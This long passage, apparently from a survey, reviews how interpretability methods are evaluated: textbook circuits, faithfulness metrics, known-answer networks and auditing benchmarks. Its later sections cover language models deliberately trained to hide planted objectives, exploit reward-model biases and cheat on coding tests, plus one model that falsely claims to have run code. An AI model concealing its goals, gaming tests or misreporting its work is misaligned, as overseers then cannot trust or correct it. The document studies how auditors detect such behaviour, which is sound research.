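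An incomplete key can also rank methods in the wrong order. Suppose a more selective method returns 22 heads, including the same 20 matches but none of the five missing heads. The F1 score, a common way to combine precision and recall, is twice the number of correct heads divided by the number of heads returned plus the number in the circuit.

| Invented example | Bolder method | Cautious method |
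|---|---|---|
| Heads returned | 30 | 22 |
| F1 against the reference circuit | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| F1 against the true circuit | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The bolder method is better, but a researcher who trusted the reference circuit would choose the cautious one. If researchers kept choosing this way, they would end up with tools that are good at rediscovering known results.

Something like this may have happened with ACDC. At a lower threshold, it kept 443 connections and did find the negative name movers, along with many heads that Wang and colleagues had not documented. Conmy and colleagues called the undocumented heads extraneous, and they may be. But Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads had failed its hardest completeness test, so it was probably missing something. Comparing ACDC's heads with those 26 cannot show whether the extra ones were part of what was missing.

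Agreement with the key is also weaker evidence than it seems, because ACDC automates the same kind of patching that produced the key. For example, a researcher and an algorithm that both test parts one at a time could miss the same head if another head takes over when it is disabled. The algorithm would then get a perfect score even though both its circuit and the key leave out that head.

Published answers cause a different problem when testing AI research agents. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, gave agents goals and hypotheses from established interpretability papers and asked them to run the experiments. They warn that an agent may rely on memorised conclusions, so their evaluation system reruns the code without access to the agent's report. In one replication, on how a model predicts acronyms, the rerun found an overlapping circuit but a correlation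 of 0.72 where the agent had reported 0.66, a discrepancy that checking the circuit alone would have missed. The agent had used only a subset of the examples.

### Testing features instead of heads

Researchers cannot simply compare the features a sparse autoencoder produces with a circuit's list of attention heads. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used the indirect-object task without using the known circuit as a reference. It patched features in Pythia-410M and measured how close the model's output came to a target. Patching a fairly small number of sparse features brought the output closer than patching principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The test covers only one behaviour.

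*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) set a harder test in GPT-2 small. It compared the autoencoders' features with "supervised" features for the task, which were fitted to properties that the researchers specified. The autoencoders found interpretable features, but these gave less control over the model than the supervised ones. The autoencoders also sometimes split a yes-or-no property into many small features, which is a fault only if the model itself treats the property as one unit. The supervised features controlled the model very well, which is some evidence that the researchers had chosen sensible units.

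In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tested a newer tool, the cross-layer transcoder, on the greater-than task. The transcoder learns sparse features that imitate the feed-forward blocks, and each feature can contribute to its own layer and every later one. Goodfire says it chose greater-than because the task's known circuit relies heavily on feed-forward blocks, which the tool analyses. Hanna and colleagues had found neurons in those blocks that lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise those of later years.

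The transcoders had 589,824 features. The team selected the most influential ones for a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and varied the starting year to see what each one did. Several features promoted larger numbers, roughly as expected. But the top feature for the answer "18" mostly promoted years above 60 whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another promoted only numbers around 11, and only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like a memorised case than a comparison. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, and also responded to phrases such as "pros and cons".

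Goodfire concludes that the results replicate the earlier work and validate the tool. It presents features with no counterpart in that work as possible discoveries, but they could also be transcoder errors or, as the team acknowledges, a result of using one prompt when Hanna and colleagues had combined many. If matches validate the tool and mismatches count as discoveries, it is hard to see which result would have counted against it.

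### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Researchers can measure faithfulness instead of comparing lists of parts, but the score depends heavily on details of the test. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. The studies differed in whether they removed whole heads or single connections, whether they replaced activations with an average or with values from a different prompt, and whether they did this at every token or only where the circuit specified.

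Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect-object circuit, which had scored 87 percent in the original paper. Other reasonable procedures gave scores above 100 percent, meaning the circuit favored the right name by a wider margin than the full model did, or below 0, meaning it scored the wrong name higher. The procedure that removed connections at specific tokens best matched the original hypothesis, and its median score was well above 100 percent.

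The percentage of the model's performance that a circuit recovers also depends on whether researchers average across sentences before or after dividing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's score differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5 and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89 percent. Dividing first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average 138 percent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures by dividing first. The percentages for individual sentences also varied widely, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many of the examples.

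Despite this variation, a faithfulness score can be informative, but only if the researcher says which task the circuit has to perform. Replacing activations with zeros also removes the information that a name should come next, which Wang and colleagues' averaging kept, so the two procedures test the circuit on different tasks. A later paper, *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), also reports scores far from 1, the value that would match the model exactly. Its circuits score from 0.07 to 3.48, and it suggests that the lowest-scoring circuit needs many more features.

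### The case for a known answer

The strongest argument for testing methods on a system people already understand comes from neuroscience. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Körding applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a microprocessor used in early home computers and game consoles. The chip has about 3,500 transistors, and engineers know what it does at every level. Jonas and Körding ran three video games on the simulated chip and removed transistors one at a time, much as interpretability researchers remove attention heads. Removing some of the transistors stopped only one of the games.

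A neuroscientist with the same data from a brain might have reported a set of "Donkey Kong" cells. The transistors had no such role, because each one carries out a simple operation that many programs can use. Other methods, such as measuring correlations between transistors, also found structure but didn't reveal how the chip processes information. The experiments worked as intended, and only knowledge of the chip showed that the obvious interpretation was wrong. Interpretability researchers rarely know a language model that well, and a circuit found by hand is a poor substitute for that knowledge because it comes from the same sort of experiment.

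### Networks with a built-in algorithm

David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind built Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The researcher writes the program, so the network's algorithm is known in advance. In one such network, the output at each position is the share of tokens so far that are "x", so the input a, x, b, x gives 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5.

Even here, which connections belong in the correct circuit depends on how the test replaces their values. One connection in the x-counting network carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, but replacing it with zeros breaks the network. Conmy and colleagues included such connections in the reference circuit, and ACDC scored 0.68 on this network when it used values from other inputs and a perfect 1 when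 it used zeros. Miller and colleagues instead kept the values from other inputs and dropped the unneeded connections from the reference circuit. ACDC and two rival methods, which they adapted to work on connections, then all recovered the circuit perfectly.

Tracr networks also differ from trained ones in that most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, tried to make known-answer networks more realistic by training them to follow a given program. They assigned each step of the program to a part of the network. During training, they replaced that part's activation with its value on another input, and trained the network to give the answer the program gives when the step's value is replaced in the same way. They also penalised the network when replacing an unassigned part's activation changed the output,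 because otherwise those parts contributed to the computation.

InterpBench has 86 networks whose weights look much more like those of ordinary trained networks. On 16 of them, ACDC clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, although Conmy and colleagues had found the two hard to tell apart using hand-found circuits. ACDC did about as well as attribution patching with integrated gradients, which estimates the effect of patching from the network's gradients (how sensitive its output is to small changes) instead of testing every connection.

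These networks are very small, and each does only one task. They have too few features to show superposition, so Gupta and colleagues did not use them to test sparse autoencoders. The training also left them with unusually small gradients, which may explain why simpler gradient-based methods did badly. Zeroing activations showed that some parts outside the intended circuits had an effect, so the built-in answers may not be entirely correct either. One of the 86 networks also follows a simplified version of a textbook example, the indirect-object circuit.

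### Parameter decomposition on toy models

Methods that split up a network's weights face the same trade-off between a known answer and a realistic network. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) look for components that add up to the original weights. They want each component to be as simple as possible, and as few components as possible to matter for any one input. Their first test was the toy model of superposition.

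The five-feature pentagon network shows what a right answer looks like. The ideal components P₁ to P₅ each keep one column of the weight matrix W and set the others to zero:

W = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + P₅.

If only the first feature is active, P₁ alone gives the same output as the full network, because the network would have removed the interference that P₁ leaves out anyway. The other four components are therefore unnecessary for that input.

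Braun and colleagues report that, apart from small errors, their method found the right components in this kind of network and in two others they had designed themselves. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) later said that the original method worked only for a very narrow range of settings. One setting was the number of components to expect for each input, which researchers know for a toy network but usually not for a language model. Their improved method, which doesn't need that setting, learns how much each piece of the weights matters for an input. It then reduces the unimportant pieces by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same.

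The improved method succeeded on all the earlier test networks and on two harder ones. But it finds only simple pieces within single layers, which researchers then have to group into full mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues say the grouping was easy because they knew the answer. A toy test can therefore show that a method can represent the right answer, but not that researchers could recognise that answer in a network they don't understand. Researchers have since moved on to a version that looks for the most damaging removals instead of random ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that no one has yet tested this version on a network with known interference to see whether it separates the interference from the circuit's logic.

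### Scoring by causal effect

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) mostly does not use a reference circuit. Its main tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The team chose the first two because they had been studied extensively, and the last two because they had not been. *MIB* warns that working on the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions". The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. GPT-2 small gets 92 percent on indirect objects and no more than 10 percent on any other task, so it is useful only for the textbook task.

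To score a circuit C, the benchmark compares it with the full model N and with a model ∅ in which every part has been replaced:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the difference between the scores of two answers. Each method has to supply circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the connections to all of them. One measure, CPR, averages f over the sizes and favours circuits that perform well. The other, CMD, averages the distance between f and 1 and favours circuits that behave like the model. If f were 0.5 over half of the range and 1.5 over the other half, CPR would be a respectable 1, but CMD would be 0.5, a poor score because 0 is best. Leaving out negative name movers can therefore improve CPR while making CMD worse.

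The team also trained one network with a known indirect-object circuit, following the InterpBench approach, and scored it by AUC. The table gives some of the results for that task.

| Method | Known circuit (AUC, higher is better) | GPT-2 small (CMD, lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (CMD, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
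| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Patching each connection gave the best result on GPT-2 small, the standard test model, but did much worse on Qwen and worse than chance on the known circuit. A researcher who tested only GPT-2 small would have picked the wrong method. Patching every connection is slow, so the team used few examples, which may explain part of the drop. Simple attribution patching, which had done poorly on InterpBench, came close to the best result on GPT-2 small. A method that fails on a small constructed network may therefore still work on a real one, contrary to what Gupta and colleagues suggest.

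Causal scoring uses real models but still needs clean tasks with a short correct answer. A good score also doesn't prove that a method has found the whole mechanism. Wang and colleagues' simpler circuit, for example, was more faithful than their full one but less complete. Researchers can also optimise for the score. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a contest built on the benchmark did well by combining several methods and discarding components whose effects were unstable.

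The benchmark's other half tests whether a method can locate a particular variable inside a model, and it again relies on human accounts of the algorithm. For the indirect-object task, Mueller and colleagues searched for the repeated name and its position only in the four S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small. Across the tasks, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons. This is an important negative result for a popular tool, but it applies only to variables that people had named in advance.

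For two-digit addition, the team looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one, as in the method taught in school. No method did better than chance in Gemma, and the best results in Llama were weak. The methods may have failed to find the variable, or the models may not add that way, in which case the answer key includes a variable they don't use.

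## Controlled experiments on models trained to show a planted behaviour

Tests built on textbook circuits depend on accepted explanations that may be wrong, and networks with a built-in algorithm are usually too small to resemble a language model. Models with a planted behaviour partly avoid both problems because they are real language models and their makers know the behaviour in advance, though not the mechanism. A researcher can confirm that a tool detected flattery in a model trained to flatter, but cannot check an account of how the weights produce the flattery.

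Researchers use these models largely to decide which interpretability tools work. If the models are atypical, researchers could focus on tools that work on these models and neglect tools that would work on a commercial chatbot.

### How researchers plant a behaviour

Researchers make most planted-behaviour models by further training a finished chatbot. In transcript distillation, they train it on example conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they train it on invented news articles, test reports and similar texts that describe the behaviour or mention it as an established fact. These documents alone can plant the behaviour. For example, a model trained on thousands of reports that an assistant called PRISM-4 flatters people will flatter people when its instructions say it is PRISM-4.

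Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used both methods on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each behaviour, they generated either 40,000 documents or 3,000 conversations that showed it, plus 3,000 ordinary conversations to keep the model normal elsewhere. The resulting models often confessed when asked directly, which would have made the test too easy. So they collected the prompts that drew confessions, removed anything revealing from the replies, and trained the models on the edited versions. A harsher form of this training, called KTO, also penalised the original confessions. The set has 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession.

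Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an influential earlier experiment in 2025. According to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, they trained a model on documents about 52 biases of reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. They then trained it further, including with reinforcement learning, to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what it had been trained to do, and three identified the objective.

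That result was encouraging, but four teams and one model are a very small sample, and people who know the answer cannot take part again. A later replication on Llama 3.3 70B used the same documents but replaced the reinforcement learning with a simpler method. Later experiments give good reason not to treat the two models as interchangeable, even though they share an objective.

### Traces on unrelated text

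Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that many planted behaviours are remarkably easy to detect for anyone who also has the original model. They ran both models on 10,000 random web texts and computed, for each of the first five token positions j,

δ_j = average of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before fine-tuning),

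using the middle layer. If the fine-tuning had changed only how the model discusses cakes, this difference should mean little on random text. But when the team translated it into words, between 20 and 80 percent of the top 20 words at the most revealing position related to the fine-tuning topic. Adding the difference back while the model wrote had a similar effect. A model trained to love cats put cats into a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

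The team gave this information to an AI agent and asked it to work out what 33 models had learned. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the general objective in 91 percent of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39 percent of cases, even with 50 questions. Both agents did worse on details, with the agent that had the extra information scoring at least 4 out of 5 on 30 percent of the models and the chat-only agent on 1 percent.

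Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. Every fine-tuning example concerns the same topic, so a model can reduce its error by always favouring that topic. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along δ with its value in the original model. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested. Predictions of ordinary web text got better in two of them, as expected if the models had overfitted. In the third, any replacement disrupted the model too much for the result to be clear. The broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot left few or no traces. The 91 percent is therefore better evidence about how researchers had made these models than about how well the tool would work on a commercial one.

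In *narrow finetuning is different*, Cloud and Slocum (2025) give a more general reason for caution. Training on a narrow set of examples does not directly constrain how the model behaves on other inputs, so many kinds of odd behaviour can appear there.

### An automated auditor and 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which let them repeat the game as often as they liked. The agent investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each tool, and an investigation counted as successful if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time.

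The most effective tools worked without access to the model's internals. In one of them, a helper model wrote many varied openings and the target continued them as plain text, outside the chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0 percent. Tools that used the model's internals raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on document-trained models with the milder training against confession. In one such model, which opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour once in 16 attempts by chatting and eight times with a sparse autoencoder. On models with the harsher KTO training, the internal tools slightly lowered the agent's average success.

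An agent can also fail to use good evidence from a tool. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming in a model that cheats on coding tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Another tool, which steers a model towards honesty, made models report faults they did not have. The agent investigated these false reports, and its success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

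The way the team trained a model affected the agent's success about as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over tools, the success rate was 51.3 percent on the easiest kind of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest, although both kinds had the same 14 behaviours. The plain-text tool reached 86.6 percent on the easiest kind, which the team had trained on plain documents. Such a model can be expected to reveal its training when asked to continue a document. A benchmark made only of document-trained models would have made this tool look far better than it is.

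### Why the behaviour rate has to match

AuditBench does not rule out that some of its models may be easier to audit because they show their planted behaviour more often. If one model shows it in 30 percent of relevant replies and another in 5 percent, an auditor who reads ten relevant replies from each has a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of seeing it at least once in the first model and a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) in the second. If the two models came from different training methods, the auditor might conclude that one method makes models easier to interpret, when it had only planted the behaviour more strongly. Tools that examine a model's internals have the same problem if stronger behaviours leave stronger traces there.

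In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) removed most of this difference. They planted three harmless behaviours in two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. One behaviour was belief in eight false facts about baking, such as that cakes need an oven at 450°F. The others were a preference for Italian food and a habit of bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military. Minder and colleagues had already used the cake facts, so this planted behaviour is becoming a standard subject too.

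The team trained models on transcripts, on documents, and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one over the other. They used each approach with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which gave six training methods. The seventh was meant to be more realistic. The team repeated the DPO stage of OLMo's normal training with less than 2.5 percent of its data changed to carry the behaviour, instead of training a finished model further. Three behaviours, two base models and seven methods give 42 models, and 19 more for checking the results bring the total to 61.

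The team adjusted the amount and speed of training until the models for each behaviour showed it about equally often, on roughly 30 percent of relevant prompts for cakes, 12 percent for Italian food and 75 percent for submarines. Nearly all had rates within six percentage points of the model with integrated training. The match is close for submarines but loose for Italian food, where the team counted 9.2 and 14.5 percent as matched. The team also checked that the behaviours rarely appeared on unrelated prompts, and left out the document-trained submarine models because an AI investigator could often identify the behaviour just by reading their replies.

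### Four techniques, and scores that depend on the recipe

Szablewski and colleagues tested each model with four techniques, and in the main comparison all four could use the original model for reference:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- Activation steering adds the difference between the two models' activations while the altered model writes, which exaggerates whatever the training changed.
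- The logit lens converts activations from inside the network directly into word scores.
- The Jacobian lens does the same after correcting for the way representations change between layers.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) showed an oracle revealing the secret word "tree" in a model trained to hint at the word without saying it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can seem to understand activations when it has only reconstructed the surrounding text and answered from that. This shortcut should help less in the Lottery tests, where the text was unrelated to the planted behaviour.

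Models that showed the same behaviour at about the same rate varied widely in how readable that behaviour was. The table gives the logit lens results for the last two of the 16 layers in the OLMo submarine models. Each score is the average probability the lens assigned to words related to the behaviour.

| Training method | Behaviour rate | Next-to-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
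| Later DPO, mixed with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Later DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, mixed with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

In the last layer, the model trained on unmixed transcripts scored 20 times as high as the one with integrated training, although it mentioned submarines slightly less often. One layer earlier, the same model scored lowest of the five. Someone who tested the lens on only one of these models, or at only one layer, could get very different results depending on which they chose.

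The rankings of training methods rarely carried over from one behaviour to another, and sometimes changed with the base model. Most consistently, integrated training gave the lowest or nearly the lowest scores with oracles and steering, for every behaviour and both base models. With the logit lens, Italian food was an exception. Models trained on submarine data that the team regenerated with a language model were usually harder to interpret than those trained on data adapted from existing conversations.

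Random variation in training is unlikely to explain the results. Szablewski and colleagues retrained the OLMo cake models twice with the data in a different order, and the scores barely changed. But the cake models were already hard to interpret, so their scores had less room to change than those of the submarine models.

Sparse autoencoders, one of the tools in Marks and colleagues' earlier auditing game, did worst of all. On prompts unrelated to the behaviour, only one of 12 Gemma models scored above the level expected from noise, and the team left the technique out of its main results. The team tried only one autoencoder, at one layer, so this is weak evidence against the technique in general.

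### Models that learned from other models

The largest drop came from distillation, in which a clean "student" model trains on the replies of a "teacher" that has the planted behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues always paired a student with a teacher built on the other base model, because related models can pass on traits through apparently unrelated text. They trained 96 students and again aimed for equal behaviour rates. With activation oracles, an investigator who did not know the behaviour identified it 16.3 percent of the time in students of trained teachers, compared with 41.1 percent in the directly trained models.

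Oracles succeeded more often when the teacher had learned the behaviour from transcripts (28.9 percent of attempts) than from documents (21.7 percent) or by DPO (5.6 percent). One possible reason, which the team did not test, is that fine-tuning data has an unnatural style that leaves detectable traces in the teacher. The student is trained only on the teacher's replies, where the behaviour appears within ordinary prose.

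Models that are harder to interpret are not necessarily more realistic. Integrated training has some claim to realism because it imitates how a fault might arise during normal development. Distilled students are useful mainly because they take few resources to train and are hard to interpret. Researchers would need to know how easy real hidden faults are to interpret before they could tell which kind of model most resembles them.

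### The disagreement about unrelated data

Minder and colleagues had proposed a simple remedy for unrealistic traces: mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one web text for every ten documents weakened the traces a good deal. With equal amounts, no agent averaged better than 2 out of 5. Szablewski and colleagues also used equal amounts, but the remedy was unreliable. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing made two models substantially harder to read and two substantially easier, and left four about the same.

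Differences in design may explain much of the conflict. Minder and colleagues kept the number of documents fixed, so mixing could also weaken the behaviour, as it did in their smallest Llama model. Szablewski and colleagues retuned the training to keep the behaviour rate constant. They also used far less data. Their unmixed OLMo cake model was trained on 960 documents, whereas Minder and colleagues had used 40,000. Minder and colleagues had found that fewer documents leave weaker traces, so the unrelated data may have had less to dilute. Minder and colleagues also tested mixing only in models trained on documents, whereas the Lottery comparisons included transcripts and DPO. Some of the unrelated data in the Lottery was flawed, since about 36 percent of the source for the transcript and DPO models was duplicates.

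Mixing can remove the traces of heavy training on a single topic, but researchers cannot assume without checking that a mixed model is a harder test.

### Damage from the extra training

Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the planted behaviour. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that existing planted-behaviour models follow instructions less well than the original models and express less coherent preferences. Some repeat training data unprompted.

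*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined whether such damage affects the tests. It started with models from *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), a set of 720 models that follow hidden decision rules, such as when to buy a car. Zhong and colleagues had trained some models to explain their rule honestly, some to explain it falsely and some to give no explanation. When the explanations were honest, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, the best internal tools added only a few percentage points of accuracy, and the logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

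Wang, Bau and Wallace used DPO to retrain 80 of the models that gave no explanation. The originals had lost much of their ability to chat and reason normally, and retraining restored most of it. The logit lens improved most on the models that recovered most. Among 19 of the Lottery models, those that had kept more general knowledge were also easier to read with the logit lens (a correlation of 0.76).

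Narrow training can leave an obvious trace, which raises the worry that planted behaviours are too easy to find, but it can also damage a model enough to hide the behaviour from a tool that would otherwise have found it. The evidence is only correlational, and the direction of the correlation varied. In a new set of models with planted medical biases, models that were less damaged by training revealed more of a racial bias but less of a gender bias.

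Their advice is to prefer DPO, avoid mixing in chat data without a specific reason, and blend the altered weights back towards the original:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_altered.

In one model with a planted age bias, setting q to 0.8 left the bias as strong as before, while a q of 0.6 or less weakened it too much. Blending also brought the model's medical accuracy and style of reasoning closer to the original's. The researchers object to chat data because it gave the models a recognisable style, such as frequent bullet points, and because their medical models had hardly any readable traces for it to remove.

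### Laboratory strains and wild specimens

Szablewski and colleagues want benchmark builders to test every tool on models made with different training objectives, data mixtures and base models, including distilled students. They also want builders to match and report behaviour rates, and not to treat any single model's score as meaningful by itself. These recommendations seem sound, but the evidence comes from models with about a billion parameters and three harmless behaviours. Models this small are probably not capable of the kind of deception that worries safety researchers, and the integrated method altered only one stage of training. AuditBench somewhat eases the concern about size, because the way researchers made its 70-billion-parameter models also mattered a great deal, though their behaviour rates were not matched.

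Matching behaviour rates across planted-behaviour models lets different laboratories compare their auditing results, much as standard mapping stocks did in fruit fly genetics. But if every model in a benchmark comes from one training recipe, that recipe strongly affects the scores, and nobody who uses the benchmark will see its effect. Using several recipes shows whether a result depends on the recipe, but not whether any of the models resembles one that acquired the behaviour without having it planted.

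*Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether a tool's advantage on planted behaviours transfers to behaviours that arise on their own. Auditors have few examples of the second kind, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* is a rare attempt to test a method on both kinds. The method trains a small random share of a model's adjustable weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, on the theory that a model which already has the behaviour will learn it faster. It distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model they came from, after a filter had removed models that did not show their behaviour clearly enough.

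The same paper then tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code, a behaviour nobody is known to have planted. When trained to make such claims using only 5 percent of its adjustable weights, the model reached 64 percent of the level it showed when all of them were trained. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which a large search had managed to draw out of the model. This comparison may make the method look better than it is, since developers train chatbots specifically against outbursts and drug advice, which could make both harder to teach. A check on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress in long conversations, avoided this problem. The model learned to give distressed replies with fewer trainable weights than it needed to learn to answer in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence.

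## Researchers' own statements: problem lists, teaching material and changes of direction

Experiments can show whether a finding or tool carries over to another model, but not why researchers chose the first one. Researchers have explained many of these choices in writing. Since 2022 they have published problem lists, reading lists, exercises and free software for newcomers, and some have explained publicly why they were changing direction. These documents can also influence the field, because people read them when deciding what to work on.

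### A list of problems to solve

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the textbook papers on induction heads and modular addition, proposed a long list of research problems for newcomers around the start of 2023. He warned that the list reflected his personal views and that he had helped produce much of the research behind it. Sharkey and colleagues drew up their 2025 list with Nanda and other contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities.

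Nanda made a separate case for toy language models, which are trained on ordinary text like larger models but have only a few layers. He argued that researchers might find circuits in them that recur in large models. His main example was induction heads, which were first found in a two-layer network. He also argued that people can learn how to reverse-engineer networks by working on small models. He was less sure of this second reason, because some techniques that work well on toy models work less well on larger ones. He guessed that the lessons carry over well enough to justify a lot of exploration, provided that people test whether they do.

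Nanda gave an earlier success as a reason to study more networks of the same kind, which is unusually direct evidence that an example can steer research. That was a single success, though, and he called the general question important and not at all obvious.

Nanda released 12 toy models to go with the problem list *200 Concrete Open Problems*. They came in three designs, each with one, two, three or four layers, and anyone could load one by changing a name in an existing notebook. According to the list's public spreadsheet, all the models started from the same initial weights and received their training data in the same order, and certain attention heads became induction heads in every design. Finding the same thing in several of these models is therefore weaker evidence of a general pattern than the number of models suggests.

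Despite its title, the spreadsheet has 339 problems. About a quarter of them (86) mention one of the four textbook results in their wording or heading. The indirect-object circuit accounts for 28, induction heads for 26, the toy models of superposition for 18, and modular addition or grokking for 15, with one problem counted in two groups. Borderline cases could change the total of 86 by two or three. Some problems extend a result, for example by checking whether the indirect-object circuit also appears in another model of about the same size. Others use a result as a test case, for example by developing an automatic way to detect the circuit's heads.

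A quarter of the problems is a lot for four results, but the list was not simply a way to promote them. None of its 40 problems on image models and reinforcement learning mentions them, and they appear in only about a fifth of the problems rated easiest. In one group of problems, the task is to find cases where standard techniques break. In another, it is to come up with toy networks that contradict common assumptions, such as that a network has a definite number of features.

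The spreadsheet gives little evidence of which problems people took up. Twelve rows list someone who was working on the problem. Eight of those involve a textbook result, but one volunteer accounts for five of the eight.

Nanda's advice on method may have had more influence than his choice of problems. He recommended studying behaviours with a one-word answer, subtracting the score of a wrong answer from that of the right one, and using pairs of prompts that differ as little as possible. When a reader who had followed his indirect-object tutorial felt lost with a one-layer model, he suggested looking for a comparable task, ideally one that a short program could solve. This advice is sensible for a beginner, but it also leads people to look in unrelated networks for tasks that resemble the textbook case, and to pass over behaviours that don't.

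### What newcomers read and practise on

In an annotated reading list also published in 2022, Nanda called a study of curve-detecting neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 "a gold standard". The study is not one of the four textbook results. The researchers wrote the weights for artificial curve detectors by hand, put them into the network and measured how well it performed. Nanda recommended the study for the quality of its evidence but warned that many of its techniques would not carry over to other models.

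He also wrote that grokking probably had little relevance to real models, and that the geometric shapes in the superposition paper did not obviously generalise. Despite these doubts, he pointed newcomers to the grokking and superposition papers for first projects, because both came with working code and ideas for further work, and the superposition models were tiny and quick to train.

In the list, Nanda also wrote that the main paper on induction heads went overboard on rigour, and he advised skimming or skipping the earlier paper's eigenvalue analysis, which used the weights to check that the heads copy. Newcomers with limited time could reasonably follow this advice, but they would learn the conclusion without much of the evidence for it. This fits the field's habit of identifying induction heads by behaviour alone, though the reading list probably did not cause that habit.

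Exercises can make a stronger impression than reading. Callum McDougall ran monthly challenges for ARENA, a training course in AI safety research. Each month he trained a network with one or two layers on a simple task, such as sorting a list, and invited people to explain as much as they could about how the network worked. He stopped after a few months because his job left him too little time.

In 2026, Bau Lab at Northeastern University revived the format with *Mech Interp Puzzles*, which provides trained weights and a starter notebook for each puzzle. One network counts the different symbols in a sequence of ten, and another finds the largest number in a list. At a lab meeting that March, a speaker recalled that McDougall's challenges had first made the subject exciting. The speaker said many students write to the lab asking to do research, and the puzzles would give them something to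 practise on and give the lab a sample of their work. They would also introduce people to software for examining models. The speaker's main reason was that a person can fully understand one of these networks, which is "extremely satisfying", while nobody ever fully understands a real model.

An example could plausibly shape someone's taste in problems through that satisfaction. The satisfaction is also a good reason to teach with small networks, since students need at least one case where they can tell whether their explanation is complete. The meeting can't show whether people who start with puzzles go on to choose similar problems.

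### Software and the laboratory mouse

Nanda also created TransformerLens, a free software library for reading and changing a transformer's activations. Researchers can begin experiments almost at once if the library supports their model, but otherwise they may have to write the basic tools first. In one problem in his spreadsheet, Nanda proposes studying T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model that TransformerLens did not support, and warns readers to "Expect major infrastructure pain." Mutant stocks had a similar effect in fruit fly genetics.

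The software can also spread textbook ideas. Four of the easiest problems are to automate the search for a known type of attention head, such as induction heads or duplicate-token heads, with the chance to add the result to TransformerLens. Once a library includes a detector for induction heads, its users can easily search any supported model for them, but they have no such shortcut for mechanisms that nobody has named yet.

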